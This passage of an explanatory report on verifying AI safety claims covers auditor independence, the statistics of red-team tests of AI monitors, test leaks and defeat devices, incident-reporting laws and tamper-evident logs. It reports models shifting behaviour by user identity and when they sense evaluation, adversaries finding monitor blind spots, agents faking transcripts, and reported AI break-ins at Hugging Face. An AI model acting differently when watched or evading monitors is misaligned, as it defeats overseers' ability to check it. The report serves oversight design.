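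More auditors would help, though training them quickly could lower the standard. The defence department has already faced this problem in assessing its contractors. Its inspector general found no process to ensure that only qualified assessors were authorised. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation with several tiers and specialities, so someone might qualify to audit information security but not the behaviour of AI models.

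Each additional auditor with deep access is another place secrets could leak from. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but outsiders have to take its word for that, much as they take an AI developer's word about its monitor.

Some audits also rely too heavily on documents. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. They could test whether its arguments made sense, but could not follow up a doubtful passage by searching the company's records or watching its staff at work. If the company had accidentally left something out of the report, the reviewers would probably have missed it.

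Access has not improved steadily. A year earlier, when METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage, it also saw sample data from earlier safety tests and a draft review by an internal team assigned to challenge the company's safety case. Early on, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that seemed crucial to the argument, but METR could not publish the answers.

Interviewing staff would not be enough either. Texas A&M officials kept quiet about exposures in the university's laboratories even when congressional auditors asked directly. An auditor needs to be able to compare what staff say with logs and incident reports, and to talk to people management hasn't chosen.

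### How current practice compares with Gujarat

METR's arrangement with Anthropic has only part of one of the four features that the experiment tested.

| Feature of the Gujarat system | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Someone else assigns the auditor | No. Anthropic invited METR |
| A central pool pays a fixed fee | Partly. METR has its own funding, but depends on companies for access |
| Independent back-checks of a random sample | No. Nobody routinely repeats a sample of METR's findings |
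| Higher pay for accuracy | No. METR's reputation may suffer if it is wrong, but nobody measures how often that happens |

METR's findings aren't necessarily as unreliable as the old pollution audits in Gujarat, where auditors sold cheap reports to clients who wanted a pass. METR has published criticism of a company that didn't pay it. But outsiders are relying more on the integrity of METR's staff than on the design of the system, and the design would matter more if a less scrupulous evaluator took METR's place.

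Back-checks would probably be the easiest feature to add. Suppose an audit of an AI developer contains 40 factual findings and 10 of them are wrong. A second evaluator with the same access who rechecked eight findings chosen at random would have about a 92% chance of catching at least one error. The second evaluator would need far less time than the first, and the public summary could give the number of errors without revealing secrets.

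Random assignment is harder while so few organisations are qualified. A regulator could still pick an auditor at random from a short list of two or three, or choose one itself. It could pay the auditor from a pool funded by all the large developers. Paying auditors for accuracy would have to wait until there were enough back-checks to show which ones were accurate.

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit standards body that would act as an "auditor of auditors". The government would approve its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, which Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals.

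The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board decides who may audit US public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them, but the companies still choose and pay their auditors. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the SEC testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. A similar body for AI could supply the back-checks of auditors' work that are missing now. Developers could still hire the auditors they liked best, unless lawmakers also gave that body the power to assign auditors.

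## Red-team tests that outsiders can rely on

Red teams test a control by looking for failures as an adversary would. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran such a test and reported it correctly, but readers may still think the result proves more than it does.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a red team tries 30 harmful actions and the monitor catches them all. Its measured catch rate is 100%, but a weaker monitor could have been lucky. One that really catches 90% would get through 30 trials without a miss

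0.90³⁰ ≈ 4%

of the time. By the usual standard of 95% confidence, a test rules out any catch rate that would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. So 30 clean trials support a claim that the monitor catches more than about 90%, and nothing stronger. Higher claims need many more trials.

| Claimed catch rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

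A good monitor can easily fail a test that allows no misses, though. One that catches 99.5% of harmful actions is better than a 99% claim requires, yet it would get through 299 trials without a miss only 22% of the time. Its developer would be tempted to repeat the test until the monitor passed. A longer test that allows some misses is fairer. If the monitor faces 2,000 trials and may miss up to 12, a pass supports the 99% claim at least as well, and the 99.5% monitor will pass about 79% of the time.

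### Publishing only the perfect test

A monitor that catches 90% has about a 12% chance of getting through a 20-trial test without a miss. If its developer runs five such tests, the chance of at least one perfect result is

1 − 0.878⁵ ≈ 48%

The developer could then truthfully announce that its monitor had caught all 20 harmful actions. If it published all five tests, readers would typically see about 10 misses in 100 trials. The chance of seeing no misses would be about 1 in 38,000.

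### Trials that are too similar or too easy

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't help predict the next, and that they are representative of what the monitor will face in use. Suppose a test of 300 harmful actions consists of ten basic actions, each worded 30 ways. If the monitor responds to every wording of an action in the same way, the test contains only ten independent trials. Ten clean trials support a catch rate above about 74%, well below 99%.

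Tests of forensic examiners have had both problems. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) discusses tests in which firearms examiners decide whether bullets came from a particular gun. On tests from one major commercial provider, examiners usually have error rates of 1% or less, and lawyers often cite these rates in court. The provider's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier.

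In 2023 the same provider issued a test that proved much harder. Three of its bullets came from a second gun, and 19% of examiners' answers about them were false matches. A fourth bullet came from a different type of gun, and 98% of examiners correctly ruled it out. A report could also correctly give the false-match rate as 14% by including that easy bullet, or as 37% by excluding both it and the roughly half of answers that were "inconclusive".

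The examiners' answers were not independent either. If each answer about the three bullets had carried a separate 19% chance of a false match, 47% of examiners would have made at least one, but only 22% did. An examiner who misjudged one bullet from the second gun probably misjudged the others too, so the hundreds of answers contain less information than the same number of independent answers would.

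An adversary who adapts deliberately breaks both assumptions. Suppose a monitor catches everything except one rare kind of action, which makes up 1% of the test cases. It scores 99% in a random test. An adversary who discovers the gap will use only that kind of action, and the catch rate will fall to zero. More random trials would measure the 99% more precisely, but it still wouldn't predict how well the monitor does against this adversary. Researchers have repeatedly found that published defences for AI systems do much worse against testers who adapt to them than in their original evaluations.

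### Guards who had seen the attack plans

Y-12, a US Energy Department site in Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. On June 26, 2003, its guards defended it in four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four, which made the site manager suspicious.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two participating members of the guard force had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before the test. Both denied that this had affected their actions or their instructions to others. The inspectors concluded that the results were tainted and that nobody should rely on them.

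Four wins out of four would have looked like good news if the manager had had no simulations to compare them with. The mismatch gave grounds for suspicion, but it proved nothing by itself because the simulations might have been wrong. Even with no leak, four wins would have shown only that the true win rate was probably above about 47%. Each mock attack cost between $50,000 and $85,000, so the site could not afford hundreds of them. AI developers can test a monitor on thousands of recorded actions for far less money.

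Several current and former guards told the inspectors that managers had leaked details of tests since the mid-1980s. Guards reportedly learned the target and the exact number of attackers about three weeks before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001. The inspectors considered this testimony compelling but found no documents to support or refute it. Two employees named by witnesses denied leaking anything. They said training and tests both focused on the site's most vulnerable areas, so a guard could mistake ordinary preparation for a leak. The guard contractor, Wackenhut, helped plan the tests, and the inspectors recommended reconsidering that arrangement.

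Test material leaked at Y-12 again in 2012, during an inspection that followed a security breach at the site. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General investigated the leak in *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012). According to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, the government had e-mailed the test to the site's main contractor, which forwarded it to a manager at the guard company. It eventually reached shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a "training aid". The document was headed "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key", but the employees said they hadn't noticed the heading. The inspectors doubted the employees' claim that nobody had meant to cheat but could not disprove it.

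### Cars that were clean only in the laboratory

Unlike Y-12, where people prepared for the test, Volkswagen built the preparation into its product. Software in its diesel cars detected an official emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only while the test lasted. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), puts the number of cars at about 590,000. In normal driving, they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful air pollutants.

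Outsiders found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired West Virginia University to fit three diesel cars with portable equipment and drive them over five routes. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* reports that one car exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. Both were under the limit when tested in the California air regulator's laboratory. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both as Volkswagens.

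The third car was a BMW, according to the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019). It met the limit on every type of route except the hilly rural one, where it exceeded the limit about tenfold. So driving on ordinary roads can't by itself explain the Volkswagens' results.

Three cars are far too few to estimate what share of diesels break the limit, but the Volkswagens exceeded it by so much that even this sample cast doubt on the official results. The university received about $69,000 for the project. Its measurements did not show why the cars polluted so much on the road, and regulators found the software only after the results had raised questions, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

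### Undercover tests at airports

In 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) first reported the results, and CNN's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015) reported that government officials had confirmed them. If the attempts were representative, the true catch rate was probably between about 1% and 12%.

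The result is more alarming if the testers were not experts, because a checkpoint that only experts can get past is much safer than one that auditors can. In 2013 the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers, called its own red-team members "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. News reports said that red teams also carried out the 2015 tests. But Roth's *TSA* (2015), testimony to Congress by the department's inspector general, says the testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training. They got consistent results at eight airports of different sizes.

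Screening failed more than half the time in another undercover round two years later, according to a source quoted in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017). That may be an improvement on the earlier 95% failure rate, but only if the two rounds were equally hard.

Undercover tests can leak too. In April 2006, the inspector general's staff had visited three of the 14 airports they planned to test when a TSA office e-mailed about 388 colleagues a warning that described one of the testers and their methods. A senior official recalled the message within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people received it, including four at airports still to be tested. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) found that nobody at TSA told the testers about the warning. TSA denied compromising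 the tests, pointing out that airport police had spread the warning first and that its own duty officer had not meant to tip anyone off.

A later comparison suggests that less dramatic leaks can also inflate results. TSA had local airport staff and visitors from headquarters run the same undercover tests. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) analysed about 15,600 of these tests, run over 18 months. In each half-year, local staff recorded higher detection rates at checkpoints than the visitors did, and the gap exceeded the margin TSA allowed. The exact rates are classified. For checked baggage, the two groups' results were close enough to meet TSA's standard.

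GAO's observers saw likely reasons. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said staff recognised the bag the testers always used. About 80 local teams also assembled their own test items, so some items may have been easier to spot. TSA had still been reporting the local results to the White House budget office as a measure of how well its screeners performed.

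### AI models that respond to who is asking

An AI model can also behave differently depending on who seems to be using it. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, tested this by giving Claude models the same tasks while varying the user's name, e-mail address and job (*User awareness in frontier models*, August 2026). The 280 users included well-known AI researchers, other celebrities and ordinary Americans.

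With prominent AI figures, Claude was on average only 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve a hard problem. The differences were much larger with some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. The researchers then compared her with ordinary users on 24 models from several companies, and reported confidence was lower in 22 of them when she was the user.

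The study measured stated confidence, grading and the handling of borderline requests, so it does not show that models hide dangerous behaviour from auditors. It does show that testing from an auditor's own account may skew the results, especially since Claude Code includes the user's e-mail address in the text the model sees. Presenting the user as an invented AI company employee produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so even an unknown auditor's identity might affect the results. But testing only with made-up names could miss how models behave towards real, prominent people. Auditors should run the same test under several identities and report any differences.

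Testers cannot reliably detect these effects by reading the model's reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its reasoning traces, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%, even though their behaviour still shifted. Anthropic also warns that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, argues that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour "when it doesn't think that you're looking". In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko also quotes Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objecting that sampling real conversations does not let anyone anticipate new problems. A developer could search records of agents' ordinary work, which avoids the problem of a model noticing a test, and also plant cases to cover dangers that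 have not yet occurred.

### Seven rules for a reliable test

Each of these rules prevents a different kind of misleading result.

| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Register the plan and pass mark before testing | Lowering the pass mark or dropping awkward trials afterwards |
| Report every run | Publishing only the perfect one |
| Let outsiders choose the planted cases | Testing only easy failures, or those the operator has already thought of |
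| Keep the timing secret | Preparing specially for the day |
| Let testers adapt | Mistaking success against a fixed list for success against an adversary |
| Disclose the testers' effort and budget | Presenting a brief search as a thorough one |
| Retest after changes | Quoting an old result, or assuming that a repair worked |

TSA's headquarters inspectors already follow part of the first rule. Before a test, they write down which results they will exclude, such as those from a screener who has seen the same item before, so that nobody can later discard results to reach a preferred answer. An AI developer could file its plan with an outside body, as medical researchers register drug trials. The register would need to list abandoned tests as well as completed ones. A developer could still rehearse in private before registering, which is one reason for outsiders to choose the test cases.

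In a seeded test, testers plant known failures and count how many the control catches. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center plants mock cases among its analysts' real ones. This avoids the special treatment that a known test can get. According to *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, laboratories may analyse a known test sample several times and report the average, although they would normally analyse a real sample once.

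Seeded tests could also help with the earlier example of a monitor whose developer had a log of 707 harmful actions, 700 of them caught by the monitor. Suppose outsiders plant 200 harmless imitations of harmful actions among the agents' ordinary work, and the monitor catches 140, or 70%. The 700 real catches then suggest that the agents attempted about

700 ÷ 0.70 = 1,000

harmful actions, with a plausible range of roughly 920 to 1,110. The developer would learn that its log was missing about 300 cases without having found any of them. The estimate is only as good as the imitations, because if they are easier to catch than real harmful actions, it will be too low.

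The results of seeded tests can go missing like any others. TSA, for example, projects images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice them. GAO's *Aviation Security* found that airports had not submitted complete results in any year from 2009 to 2014. Having software send every result directly to an outsider would solve much of this problem.

Tests are hard to keep secret. TSA's headquarters inspectors tell an airport's security director just before they begin, then test several checkpoints at once and leave after the first round, because word soon spreads. An AI developer would also need a few people to know about a test so that nobody mistook it for a real emergency, but the people who run the monitor should not know.

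Testers who are free to adapt will look for the control's weakest point, so their success rate is not an estimate of how often the control fails in ordinary use. A developer should report that rate separately from the result of a random test. Anthropic similarly warns that when it searches its own models for bad behaviour, differences in rates between models may partly reflect which scenarios the testers happened to find.

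Readers also need to know how hard the testers tried. Suppose a system has a serious flaw and a capable tester has a 2% chance of finding it each day. The chance that the tester has found nothing is still about 90% after five days, but only about 13% after 100 days. "Our red team found no serious flaws" could describe either search. Who employs the testers also matters, for the same reasons as with auditors.

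A control still needs to be retested after an operator spends money on improving it. After a 2009 review found problems with the screening of checked baggage, TSA spent more than $550 million on equipment and training, but when Roth's office retested the system in 2014, it found no improvement. A monitor also needs retesting whenever the agents it watches change, and the retest should use new cases, not the ones the team has already fixed.

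### What to publish and what to seal

Operators may object that publishing test details would help attackers. Roth criticised TSA harshly but agreed it was right to classify his results and the specific weaknesses his auditors found. Published cases could also end up in the training data of later AI models, which might then recognise the test.

The operator can keep the test cases secret and still publish the protocol and the totals, including false alarms and the testers' budget. The public version of GAO's airport report omits the totals, so readers learn that local tests made security look better than it was, but not how many weapons got through.

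Publishing a total can still be risky, because a report that a checkpoint catches 4% of weapons might encourage an attacker who would otherwise have been deterred. A developer with a very weak monitor could reasonably repair it before publishing, as long as the registered plan set a deadline and the developer then published the results from both before and after the repairs. Without a deadline, the developers with the worst results would have the strongest excuse not to publish.

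A useful public statement about the monitor advertised with a 99% catch rate could fit in a paragraph. It might say that outsiders planted 2,000 harmful actions between March and May, and that the monitor could miss at most 12 to pass but missed 31, and also blocked 0.5% of harmless actions. It might add that two testers then spent 40 days looking for weaknesses and found one serious flaw, which the company had until August to fix before a retest. The monitor would have failed, but the company could still honestly advertise a catch rate of about 98% on the planted cases. An outside body would keep those cases sealed and could open them if anyone disputed the count.

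## Incident reporting and records that outsiders can verify

Red-team tests measure how a control handles failures that testers planted. To learn what goes wrong in ordinary use, outsiders depend on reports from people who may lose money or their jobs by making them. American aviation has spent fifty years trying to give people a reason to file such reports.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

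On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

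The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It soon asked NASA to receive the reports, because NASA researches aviation but does not punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

A pilot who strays to the wrong altitude can report it to NASA on a form. Two analysts screen the report within five working days, and one of them may phone the pilot with questions. NASA then removes anything that could identify the people involved, returns the strip of the form with the pilot's name on it as a receipt, and destroys the original, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*.

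That receipt is valuable. The FAA may not use the report against the pilot, but it may hear of the mistake from someone else and rule that the pilot broke the rules. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will still not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
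- the pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days.

For a pilot, reporting a mistake works like free insurance against suspension. If a suspension would cost the pilot $20,000 and there is a 5% chance that the FAA will learn of the mistake, filing a report is worth $1,000. Reporting a mistake that nobody else could have noticed has no such benefit, so pilots probably report those less often.

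NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and now usually receives more than 10,000. These counts are a poor measure of how safe flying is, because they also depend on how many flights there are. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. According to FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of reports enter the database, so outsiders can't read most of them.

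The reports are more useful for finding hazards. NASA has sent out over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. NASA could not have ordered this change, because it has no authority to correct reported problems.

### More than 15,000 recorded warnings

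On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Several tracking systems had already recorded more than 15,200 incidents since 2021 in which helicopters and airliners near the airport had less than their normal separation, including 85 especially close calls, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB* (2026).

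The FAA mostly reviewed these events one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and missed the pattern. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* concludes that the agency had the data but did not analyse it well enough or act in time. Investigators also heard that air traffic staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reporting because it made the facility look bad.

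The FAA regulates aviation but also runs air traffic control, so as an operator it had its own reasons to keep incident numbers low. Its air traffic branch declined to give accident investigators some of the data they requested. An office that collects AI incident reports would need people who look for patterns across companies, and it should not be responsible for any of the systems in the reports it receives.

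### Who should receive the report?

The aviation system excludes accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on with the names attached. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* therefore describes voluntary reports as a complement to mandatory ones. The two kinds of report give people different reasons to come forward.

| Design | Main reason to report | Main reason to stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory report to a regulator | Penalties for hiding an incident | The report may start an investigation |
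| Confidential report to a neutral body | Protection from punishment | Little to gain if nobody else noticed |
| Public posting | Penalties, and some credit for candour | Bad publicity |
| Whistleblower channel | Conscience, and sometimes a reward | Risk to a career |

Confidentiality can greatly change a company's calculation, as Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting shows. Suppose an incident would cost an AI developer $10 million in lost business if it became public, and a regulator could add a $1 million fine for hiding it. If the regulator publishes every report, the developer loses $10 million by reporting and $11 million if caught hiding the incident. Hiding it is the better bet unless the chance of discovery is above

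10 ÷ 11 ≈ 91%

If the regulator keeps reports confidential, reporting might cost only $500,000 in staff time and legal advice, and the threshold falls to about 5%. But then the public can't check anything. One compromise is to keep each report confidential but publish detailed totals, as Canada does for laboratory exposures. Full public posting, which NIH has proposed for American laboratories, requires the regulator to have a much better chance of catching operators who don't report.

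Copying the aviation system for AI would be difficult. Thousands of pilots could have made any given mistake, but only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, so readers might guess which company a report describes even if it isn't named. The government also can't offer AI engineers the same protection, because they mostly fear their employers, whereas pilots fear losing a government licence that the FAA can promise not to suspend.

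### What the new AI laws require

California, New York and the European Union have all chosen mandatory or semi-mandatory reporting to a regulator. California's law, SB 53, applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines by the computing power used to train them. New York's law is the RAISE Act. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents, and developers of general-purpose AI can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act.

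| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
| What counts as an incident | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Close to California's definition | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, infrastructure or basic rights; serious security breaches |
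| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
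| Misleading safety statements | Banned, with an exception for reasonable mistakes | Banned | No specific ban on public claims, but fines for misleading regulators |

The California entries come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March brought New York's law closer to California's but kept New York's shorter deadline. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The fines come from the AI Act rather than the code.

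The EU has also tried to make reporting less frightening. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm doubts whether this will hold in practice.

All these deadlines start only once the developer knows something about the incident. Anthropic told the police about Claude's false murder tip nine days after finding it. If California's and New York's laws had covered the tip, Anthropic would have met California's 15-day deadline but missed New York's 72-hour one.

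### The hack that California's law did not cover

California said the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The law's definitions help explain how such a serious event could fall outside it. A model that escapes its developer's control triggers the rule only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the risk must involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

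The false murder tip and Anthropic's summer break-ins would probably fail all these tests. By the law's standard they are near misses, the kind of event that gave warning of the collisions at Dulles and Reagan National. California encourages developers to voluntarily report incidents involving less powerful models, but it has no equivalent provision for less serious incidents.

Pressure to widen SB 53 came quickly. In August, OpenAI asked for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting tougher law*). Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that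 California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Several of these authors have since moved to AI companies or, in one case, to the state office that receives incident reports.

Illinois has passed a similar law, but federal law could displace it, along with California's and New York's. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act, according to National Law Review. An executive order can't overturn a state law; that would take Congress or a court. California's SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. California may also accept reports made under equivalent federal rules, and New York's law has a similar provision, according to Davis Polk.

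Nobody outside the government yet knows how many incidents developers have reported. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the state's page for submitting reports, gives no figures. The law also exempts the reports from public-records requests, which the Sunshine Project used to uncover the infection at Texas A&M. From January 2027, the state must publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed. If the first summary contains no incidents, the high threshold for reporting would be enough to explain why.

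### When a misleading claim breaks the law

SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. For large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

The ban would cover the hypothetical developer's 99% claim only if its monitor guards against catastrophes. Consumer protection law would instead cover a false claim that the monitor stops agents from leaking customers' addresses, as it covered Workado's claim.

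The law excuses a statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A chief executive who sincerely repeats last year's 99% figure without asking whether the agents have changed might be acting in good faith but not reasonably. This standard is sensible because it gives executives a reason to check for such changes before repeating old figures.

The penalty for breaking the ban is weak. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also obey the ban, but the law's penalty clause does not mention them. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a competitor or customer who spots a false claim has to persuade that office to act.

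### Employees who know the real number

An attorney general will often need someone inside the company to point out that a claim is false. SB 53 protects employees who reasonably believe that their company poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has broken the law, and who report this to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company.

This protection covers only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group. An engineer who builds payment software and notices that nobody has connected the monitor might not be covered. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a violation, but a dangerous practice may be legal.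 SB 53 also doesn't protect employees who go to a journalist or an independent evaluator such as METR.

The protection is fairly strong for those it covers. An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. Every quarter, they must share the reports with their directors, except any director whom a report accuses.

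SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, however. Kevin Berich received $851,000 for exposing MORSECORP's security score, and an AI engineer who gives up a well-paid job may need more than the prospect of a fair lawsuit. New York's final law leaves out whistleblower protections and outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

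### Estimating what two lists both missed

Even when every reporting channel is open, some incidents will go unrecorded. An outsider with a second list, compiled independently of the operator's, can use the overlap between the two to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations.

Suppose an AI developer lists 40 incidents over a year. Outsiders, working from customer complaints and their own research, list 25, and 10 incidents appear on both lists. The outsiders found 10 of the developer's 40, or a quarter. If they found a quarter of all incidents, their 25 must be a quarter of the total:

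40 × 25 ÷ 10 = 100

The two lists together contain 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 different incidents, so about 45 of the estimated 100 are on neither list. Because only 10 incidents are on both lists, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 70 to 170. Even 70 is well above the 40 that the developer listed.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Serious incidents usually break this assumption because everyone notices them. Suppose the true total was 150 incidents, 50 serious and 100 minor, and each list caught 60% of the serious ones and 10% of the minor ones.

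| | Really happened | On each list | On both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 50 | 30 | 18 | 50 |
| Minor | 100 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| All together | 150 | 40 | 19 | 84 |

Pooling all kinds of incidents would give an estimate of 84, little more than half the true number. Estimating each kind separately fixes the problem here, though an estimate based on a single overlapping incident is not very reliable. The total will also be too low if the outsiders copied cases from the developer's announcements, or if there were incidents that neither side could detect.

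Poor matching, by contrast, raises the estimate. If the two lists describe the same events so differently that a researcher recognises only 5 of the 10 matches, the estimate doubles to 200. Anyone comparing lists of laboratory accidents would have had this problem with the sparse American reports to Congress. A date and a short description of each event would prevent most of these missed matches.

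California could eventually try this, because its reporting portal accepts incidents from both developers and the public. The state would first have to lower its reporting threshold, since a handful of catastrophes is too few for an estimate. It would then have to publish how many incidents both groups reported.

### Records that nobody can quietly change

Comparing lists is of little use if a company can edit its own after seeing the other. Cryptography offers a cheap way to prevent that without making the list public. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the file now and reveals the file later. For the plan of a monitor test, it would work like this:

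1. The developer writes down its plan, including the pass mark of at most 12 misses in 2,000 trials, and adds a long random number at the end.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. This string is the fingerprint.
3. It files the fingerprint in a dated public register that it cannot edit.
4. It runs the test.
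5. It publishes the plan and the random number. Anyone can put them through the same formula and check that the fingerprints match.

If the monitor missed 31 and the developer changed the pass mark from 12 to 40, the fingerprint would change completely. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second plan with the same fingerprint. The random number stops people from guessing what the file contains. Without it, if the file held only a catch rate in whole percentages, a competitor could fingerprint all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

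The same method protects a log that grows every day. Each day's entry includes the fingerprint of the day before, so deleting an incident from March would change every fingerprint since. Arranging the fingerprints in a tree also lets the developer reveal one entry and prove that it belongs to the log without showing the rest. For a log of a million entries, the proof takes about 20 fingerprints.

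Such records could settle some of the disputes that follow a breach, like how many victims 23andMe knew of when it first told investors about its breach. If a company fingerprinted its internal estimates every evening, a court that later obtained them could check that nobody had rewritten them. SB 53 already requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years. If developers also filed a fingerprint of each unredacted version at publication, it would be possible to check later that the retained copy had not been changed.

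A dishonest developer could still file fingerprints of five different test plans and reveal only the one that its monitor passed. The register therefore has to show how many plans each developer has filed, and the developer should have to reveal all of them by a set date.

Fingerprints prove that nobody has altered a record since its date, but not that the record was complete or true to begin with. The earlier log with 707 harmful actions would get a valid fingerprint even though 293 actions are missing from it. A transcript that an AI agent faked before the log was sealed would also get a valid fingerprint.

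### Proving which test was run

A fingerprint of the plan also doesn't show that the developer followed it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running safety tests inside a secure part of a computer chip that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read or tamper with.

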